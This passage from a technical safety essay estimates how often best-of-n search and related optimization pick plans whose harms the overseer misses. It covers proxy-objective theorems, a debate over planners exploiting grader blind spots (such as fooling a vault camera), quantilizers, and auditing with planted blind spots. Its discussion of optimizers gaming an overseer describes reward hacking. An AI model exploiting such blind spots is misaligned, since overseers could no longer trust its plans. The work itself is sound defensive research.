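| one in a trillion | one in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | 500 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in 2 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| 0.001 | one in 2 million trillion | 1 million terabytes |

The baseline has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. The formula includes only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is about ten bits if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, even though a complete description of an outcome may well fill terabytes. For this part of the formula to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion).

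Attainability could be small enough if an outcome is the complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, because the agent could rarely produce one exact record on demand. But the independence assumption is then hard to accept, because two records that differ only in the timestamp of one log entry would have to be unrelated in value.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which the agent can generalize. They sort outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards in different cells. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the cell. They argue that generalizing need not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a is no higher for the cell than for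 a single outcome.

The conclusion depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach the cell in 63% of environments, and the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about six. Real environments presumably lie somewhere between these two cases. The very large figures hold only if whole categories of equally good outcomes are almost always out of reach together, and nobody has measured whether they are.

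The assumption of a fixed objective also matters. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually patch an objective once somebody has identified a particular failure, but that listing all the failures beforehand is difficult. They propose continual learning as one way to avoid needing a complete list, in which the designer keeps correcting the agent while it acts or the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. This does little about hidden harms, though, because people don't correct harms they haven't noticed.

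Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The agent now maximizes its proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the best policies available to somebody who knows neither the environment nor the true reward. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy that fits within them, optimized to some degree, does better on average than those uninformed policies. The theorem requires only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that choosing among them can bring a gain.

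This supports the view that a weak search can be useful even when fully maximizing its objective would be disastrous. But the theorem only shows that some suitable proxy and degree of optimization exist. The improvement may be tiny, a given proxy may not be suitable, and the theorem doesn't establish whether best-of-1,000 is weak enough to be safe.

### Whether capable agents maximize over plans

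A real system might never resemble the agent in these theorems. Alignment researchers have argued about this since 2022, mainly over designs where one component proposes plans and another grades them.

One side argues that the danger depends on what the planner is trying to do. If the SmartVault's planner aims for a high grade, any plan that fools the overseer serves its purpose, so it has a reason to look for one. A planner that aims to keep the diamond in the vault has no such reason. It may grade several plans and choose the best, but it uses the grades only to find a good plan, so a plan that exploits a mistake in its own judgement would defeat its purpose. It can also avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it. Supporters of this view accept that such a planner will sometimes overrate a plan and act on it, but they claim it will not search for its own errors. They are also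 pessimistic about making graders secure, and one of them was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against equally intelligent planners.

Critics reply that the number of errors depends on which plans the system considers, regardless of its aims. If the grader stays the same but a blind search for the highest grade replaces a model that suggests ordinary plans, misleading plans become more common because the search reaches stranger ones. Similarly, a person who considers more and odder ideas is more likely to find a brilliant one, but also a terrible one that seems brilliant.

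They also believe that a good enough grader could keep the planner from exploiting it. It would see all the reasoning behind a plan, reject plans to search for its weaknesses, and block large increases in the planner's capability unless the grader improved as well. Besides, a developer has to train a planner to care about the diamond, and training relies on somebody's judgement. If the overseer rewards the planner for holding a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the planner may learn to care about pictures, and the overseer's blind spots would then affect what the planner wants.

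Some participants suspected that the first side had in mind much weaker optimization than they did, such as a chatbot trained largely by imitation. Others argued that planning against a learned evaluation is unavoidable for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. In one long exchange, the two sides nearly agreed. Neither thought one design was obviously better, but one side still found planners with their own goals more promising, and the other leaned towards grading for cases where people do not yet know what they want.

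The critics are right about best-of-n, where the selection happens outside the planner. Even if the planner aims to protect the diamond, the overseer's errors affect which of its 1,000 plans is chosen, and the amplification factor applies in full. The planner's aims affect the other term, s. If the first side is right, s could be close to zero for a planner with good aims and large for one that aims for high grades and knows more than the predictor. An agent that compares 20 plans and carries out the one it rates highest is running a search with n = 20, and its own blind spots replace the overseer's.

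An auditor could separate the two effects by comparing plans with equal scores from the original and trained models, using planted blind spots so that harms are common enough to count. Best-of-n and idealized reinforcement learning change how often each score occurs, but not the share of harmful plans at a given score. If the trained model's plans are harmful more often at the same score, selection by score cannot be the whole explanation. The cause might be a proposer that exploits what the overseer misses, or a drift in behaviour unrelated to the score. In both cases the auditor should use the trained model's own harm rates, because an estimate based on the original model's rates would be too low.

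## Putting the estimate together and acting on it

Suppose the system in the running example makes 10,000 decisions a year and each time carries out the best of 1,000 plans. With a base rate of one in a million, the expected number of hidden harms a year is 0.01 times the amplification factor.

| Amplification factor | What could produce it | Expected hidden harms a year | Chance of at least one |
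|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm unrelated to the score | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 4 | Correlation of about 0.1 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 40 | Correlation of about 0.3 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 200 | Correlation of about 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,000 | Harmful plans outscore all others | 10 | 99.995% |

The last column assumes the decisions are independent, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − e^(−expected number). The expected number doesn't need this assumption. If harms came in groups of ten, perhaps because the SmartVault uses the same gas at ten sites, a factor of 200 would still give two expected harms a year. But the chance of a year with any harm would fall from 86% to about 18%, and such a year would typically bring ten or more. An operator who could survive one accident but not ten should therefore worry more about clustered harms, even though they make a year without harm more likely.

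A year with no known harm is also weak evidence that the factor is low. With a factor of 40, two years in three pass without any hidden harm, and the harms that do occur may not be discovered until later.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a base rate of one in a million, 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, which together give 0.41 expected harms a year. Each row changes only one assumption. The first four rows use the jointly normal model of score and harmfulness.

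| What changes | Range | Expected hidden harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 100 to 10,000 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| Base rate | one in 10 million to one in 100,000 | 0.054 to 3.0 |
| Correlation, sign known | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.043 to 2.1 |
| Correlation, sign unknown | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.000012 to 2.1 |
| Joint extremes | normal to shared factor with ten degrees of freedom | 0.41 to 3.5 |

The number of candidates affects the estimate least. A hundredfold increase raises the estimate only about fivefold, because the average winning score rises slowly, from 2.51 to 3.85 standard deviations. The number of candidates is also the only input that the operator knows exactly.

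If the auditor knows that the correlation is positive, the base rate and the correlation matter about equally. A tenfold error in the base rate changes the estimate by a factor of only about 7.4, because under this model the search amplifies common harms less than rare ones. If the sign of the correlation is in doubt, that uncertainty matters more than anything else in the table. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore first find out whether harmful plans tend to score above or below average, and then whether some of them score at the very top.

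This ranking depends on having some evidence about the correlation. Without any, the auditor has only the ceiling, which grows roughly in proportion to both the base rate and the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the ceiling from one expected harm a year to about 100.

Errors in different inputs can also combine. Suppose the base rate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Each error changes the estimate by a factor of roughly seven. If both went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of about 50. If the errors are independent, a more typical combined factor is

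e^√((ln 7.4)² + (ln 7)²) ≈ 16

which gives a range of about 0.03 to 7 expected harms a year. The errors may well not be independent, because a newly discovered kind of harm changes the base rate and brings its own correlation with the score.

### Reporting the result

The form below, filled in for the running example, records what a reader needs to use or challenge the estimate. A single figure, such as 0.4 harms a year, would omit most of that information.

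| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Hidden harms among 10,000 selected plans |
| Central estimate | 0.4 |
| Range | 0.03 to 7, for independent errors in base rate and correlation |
| Ceiling | 10 at the assumed base rate, 100 if the base rate is ten times higher |
| Base rate and its source | One in a million, assumed |
| Dependence and its source | Correlation of 0.3, jointly normal, assumed |
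| Candidates and their source | 1,000 independent draws, from the design of the search |
| Search covered | Best-of-n from a fixed base policy, with one overseer |
| Not covered | Proposals shaped by scores, and proposers that know more than the predictor |
| Redo the estimate if | The base policy, the overseer or the number of candidates changes |

The source entries show that two of the three inputs are assumptions. A real report might instead give the base rate as "below one in 100,000, from 300,000 clean plans re-examined by toxicologists who found 60 of 100 planted harms". A reader could then see that the limit needs correcting, because the toxicologists missed four in ten of the planted harms.

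The ceiling should have its own line because it does not depend on the correlation or on the shape of any distribution. If the ceiling is acceptable, nobody has to determine either one. Otherwise, the case for running the system rests on the evidence about dependence, which readers should be able to find quickly.

### Errors that leave traces

Several mistakes can spoil an estimate even when the arithmetic is right. Most of them show up in data the operator already has.

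| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting correlated candidates as independent | Winners score lower than n independent draws from the pooled scores would predict, and harmful candidates crowd into a few batches |
| Leaving out reruns or earlier selection | Winners score higher than n draws would predict |
| Comparing search methods by their KL divergence | Two systems with equal KL differ widely in average score, or in how many outputs became over 1,000 times as likely |
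| Taking the base rate from plans that a search had already selected | The audited plans crowd near the top of the score scale instead of spreading over it |
| Using a second source of truth with the overseer's blind spots | The source misses planted harms that the overseer also misses |
| Using an outdated base policy | Scores of fresh unselected plans no longer match those in the audit |
| Extrapolating from a small search | Predicted and measured harm rates drift apart as n grows |

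The first two mistakes push the winners' scores in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. An operator who reruns a search over very similar candidates might see exactly the average score the formula predicts. Checking the logs for reruns is therefore better than relying on the scores alone.

### Testing the method on a known blind spot

The last mistake in the table shows up only if somebody measures harm after selection, which is hard when the harm is unknown and one in a million. An auditor can instead plant a blind spot, using a harm that is more common and fully recorded.

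*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) includes a simple example from the computer game Video Pinball. A player can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey used the in-game score as the explicit objective and defined true performance as that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped. That time can be read directly from the game, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the player used the trick.

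For an overseer of plans, the auditor would choose a feature such as exposure to a toxic gas and train the overseer on labels that ignore it, keeping the input format unchanged. On half of the tasks, the auditor would measure the base rate of the withheld harm and the scores of harmful plans, then use these to write down a predicted harm rate for several values of n. The auditor would then run the actual search on the other half and count the harmful plans among the winners.

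With a base rate of one in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.3, the jointly normal model predicts the following.

| Candidates (n) | Predicted harm rate | Ceiling | Searches needed for about 25 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34% | 1.0% | 7,400 |
| 100 | 0.76% | 9.5% | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 63% | 1,800 |

Twenty-five harms give a relative standard error of about 20%, which is small enough to tell these predictions apart from one another and from a flat rate of 0.1%. The largest search needs 1.8 million candidate plans, but the auditor checks only the winners. The earlier calculation from a single pool of scored plans takes less work, but it assumes the candidates are independent, so it can't show whether they are in the real search.

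The way a prediction fails helps locate the mistake. If the measured rate exceeds the predicted rate by the same factor at every n, the base rate is probably wrong. If the prediction holds at 10 candidates but fails at 1,000, the assumed link between harm and very high scores is wrong. A measured rate clearly above the ceiling means the base rate is too low or the candidates do not come from the policy the auditor measured.

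One success shows only that the method worked for one feature. An auditor who repeats the test with ten features could use the spread of errors as a guide to the likely error for unknown harms. This assumes that unknown blind spots resemble the withheld features, and that a method tested at one in 1,000 still works much further out in the tail, at one in a million.

### Selecting less hard

An operator who finds the estimate too high can reduce the number of candidates. With 100 candidates instead of 1,000, the ceiling falls tenfold, but at a correlation of 0.3 the expected number of harms falls only from 0.41 to 0.16. The average winning score drops by about 0.7 standard deviations. True value drops by less if part of the score is error, and may not drop at all if the larger search had already passed the point where average quality peaks.

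Another possibility is to pick at random among the best plans. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that does this a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her 2016 paper, gives the main guarantee that choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

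The proof is short. If the base distribution proposes an action with probability D, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D/q, because all the probability from the rest of the distribution moves into a fraction q of it. Averaging any cost that is never negative over the quantilizer's actions therefore gives at most 1/q times its average over the base distribution. Hidden harm is a cost of this kind, so

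chance of hidden harm ≤ base rate / q

This also answers the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might achieve it by building a second system that maximizes without restraint. If the base policy proposes such a plan once in a million times, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% carries it out at most once in 10,000.

Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top n/M of n candidates, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The total variation distance between this rule's output distribution and the exact quantilizer's is at most 1/n, so the probability of any event differs by at most 1/n. The next table compares the rule with drawing fewer candidates.

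| Rule | Average winning score, in standard deviations | Expected harms a year, correlation 0.3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.41 | 10 |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Random pick from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.058 | 0.1 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.050 | 0.1 |

At the same ceiling, the random pick gains 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations over the smaller search, but it needs at least ten times as many candidates and has a slightly higher expected number of harms. This fits Taylor's result that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better, but the improvement is small. The practical advantage is the fixed ceiling, which an operator can't raise by adding computing power. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a fixed ceiling doesn't matter, because their rule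 also has a parameter to tune.

Carey examined when the guarantee holds. True performance is the score plus an unscored remainder, which lowers the performance of human demonstrations by at most k on average. If the remainder can only lower performance, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average score minus k/q. But if the remainder can also raise performance without limit, large unscored benefits among low-scoring actions can offset large losses among high-scoring ones in the average, so we can infer little about the top fraction from a small k. Plain imitation then gives the best guarantee, although full maximization sometimes does if the possible loss has a limit. The bound on hidden harm avoids this problem because its base rate counts only harms, so benefits elsewhere cannot offset them.

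Carey's experiments give only modest support. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They achieved better true performance than reinforcement learning on the flawed score in all three. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations in only one, where the simulated robot had to hop forward and the score rewarded leaning forward. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including Video Pinball, the task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey had only 380 demonstrations of that game, so the top 1% would be about four.

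*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies random choice to an agent that observes a false reward in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. The paper's bound is tightest when the threshold is 1 − √f, where f is the share of corrupt states, or 0.999 if one state in a million is corrupt. A lower threshold admits worse states, while a higher one excludes more uncorrupted states and so makes the agent more likely to pick a corrupt one. The average loss approaches zero when f is small, but setting the threshold this way requires an estimate of f, much as the bound on hidden harm requires a base rate.

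MIRI's announcement also acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do poorly in repeated games. If a proposer fills its output with trivial variants of one dangerous plan, the bound still holds, but the base rate is higher. If a harm requires several successive choices, the factors for each choice multiply, as in a step-by-step search, so the operator has to apply the limit to whole plans.

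A KL budget tied to the amount of preference data instead stops optimization once further optimization would no longer improve average quality. If the operator sets the budget correctly, it need not reduce quality. In the earlier example the budget came to about 8,200 candidates, so it would not restrict a search over 1,000. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit on gains for noisy labels as for exact ones, so the formula doesn't tighten the budget when labels are less reliable. They suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the predicted pattern appears. An operator who wants to limit hidden harm needs a separate cap on how much more likely any plan can become.

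### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

The measures so far treat all high-scoring plans alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of plans that look unusual, because they expect a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those. Their method, which they call caution, is a form of pessimism, meaning that it judges an option by a low estimate when its value is uncertain.

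They train a small second network on typical answers from the base policy. Its task is to reproduce the reward model's internal features, the numbers that an intermediate layer computes for each answer. It does this well for answers like those in its training data and badly for others. The search then selects the answer with the highest

score − λ × (error of the second network)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation is of the same order as scoring the answers once.

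The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, and up to 512 candidates per question. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two tasks, harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning problems, tested whether the penalty also worked on other kinds of problems.

| Task | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Score with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
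|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 candidates, the penalty improved accuracy on every task. On the two unfamiliar tasks, however, the reward model alone with the best number of candidates would have been more accurate than the score and penalty together at 512. Finding that number requires some correct answers, which an operator may not have. The penalty alone was also more accurate than the combination on those two tasks, so adding the reward model's score reduced accuracy there.

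The penalty's weight, λ, did not need fine tuning on GSM8K. In a separate comparison where λ ranged from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only), accuracy at 512 candidates was 71.2% at 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The choice of features mattered more, as accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the second network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. Larger second networks reproduced the features more accurately but selected answers slightly less well, because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers.

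Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it didn't follow the required format. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring the usual format. The penalty could also push down a good plan because it is original, and this problem is hard to assess with questions that have one right answer. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on safety tasks but did not test it on them.

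For hidden harm, the main weakness is the assumption that the reward model is accurate on typical answers, which fails when familiar plans fall in a blind spot. Suppose the SmartVault's base policy often proposes a gas that causes illness only weeks later. The second network was trained on many plans with the gas, so its error is small and the penalty hardly changes their scores. Even a gas that rarely appears in plans may avoid a large penalty if the reward model's features do not distinguish it from a harmless one, because the second network's target is then the same for both.

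The penalty can even make such harms more common among the winners. If harm is unrelated to the score and the penalty in effect removes half of all plans, all harmless, the harmful share of the remaining plans doubles and the amplification factor rises from 1 to 2. The ceiling stays at n, because the search still keeps the plan with the highest penalized score. An operator can measure both effects by running the withheld-feature test with and without the penalty, once for a harm found in unusual plans and once for a harm found in ordinary ones.
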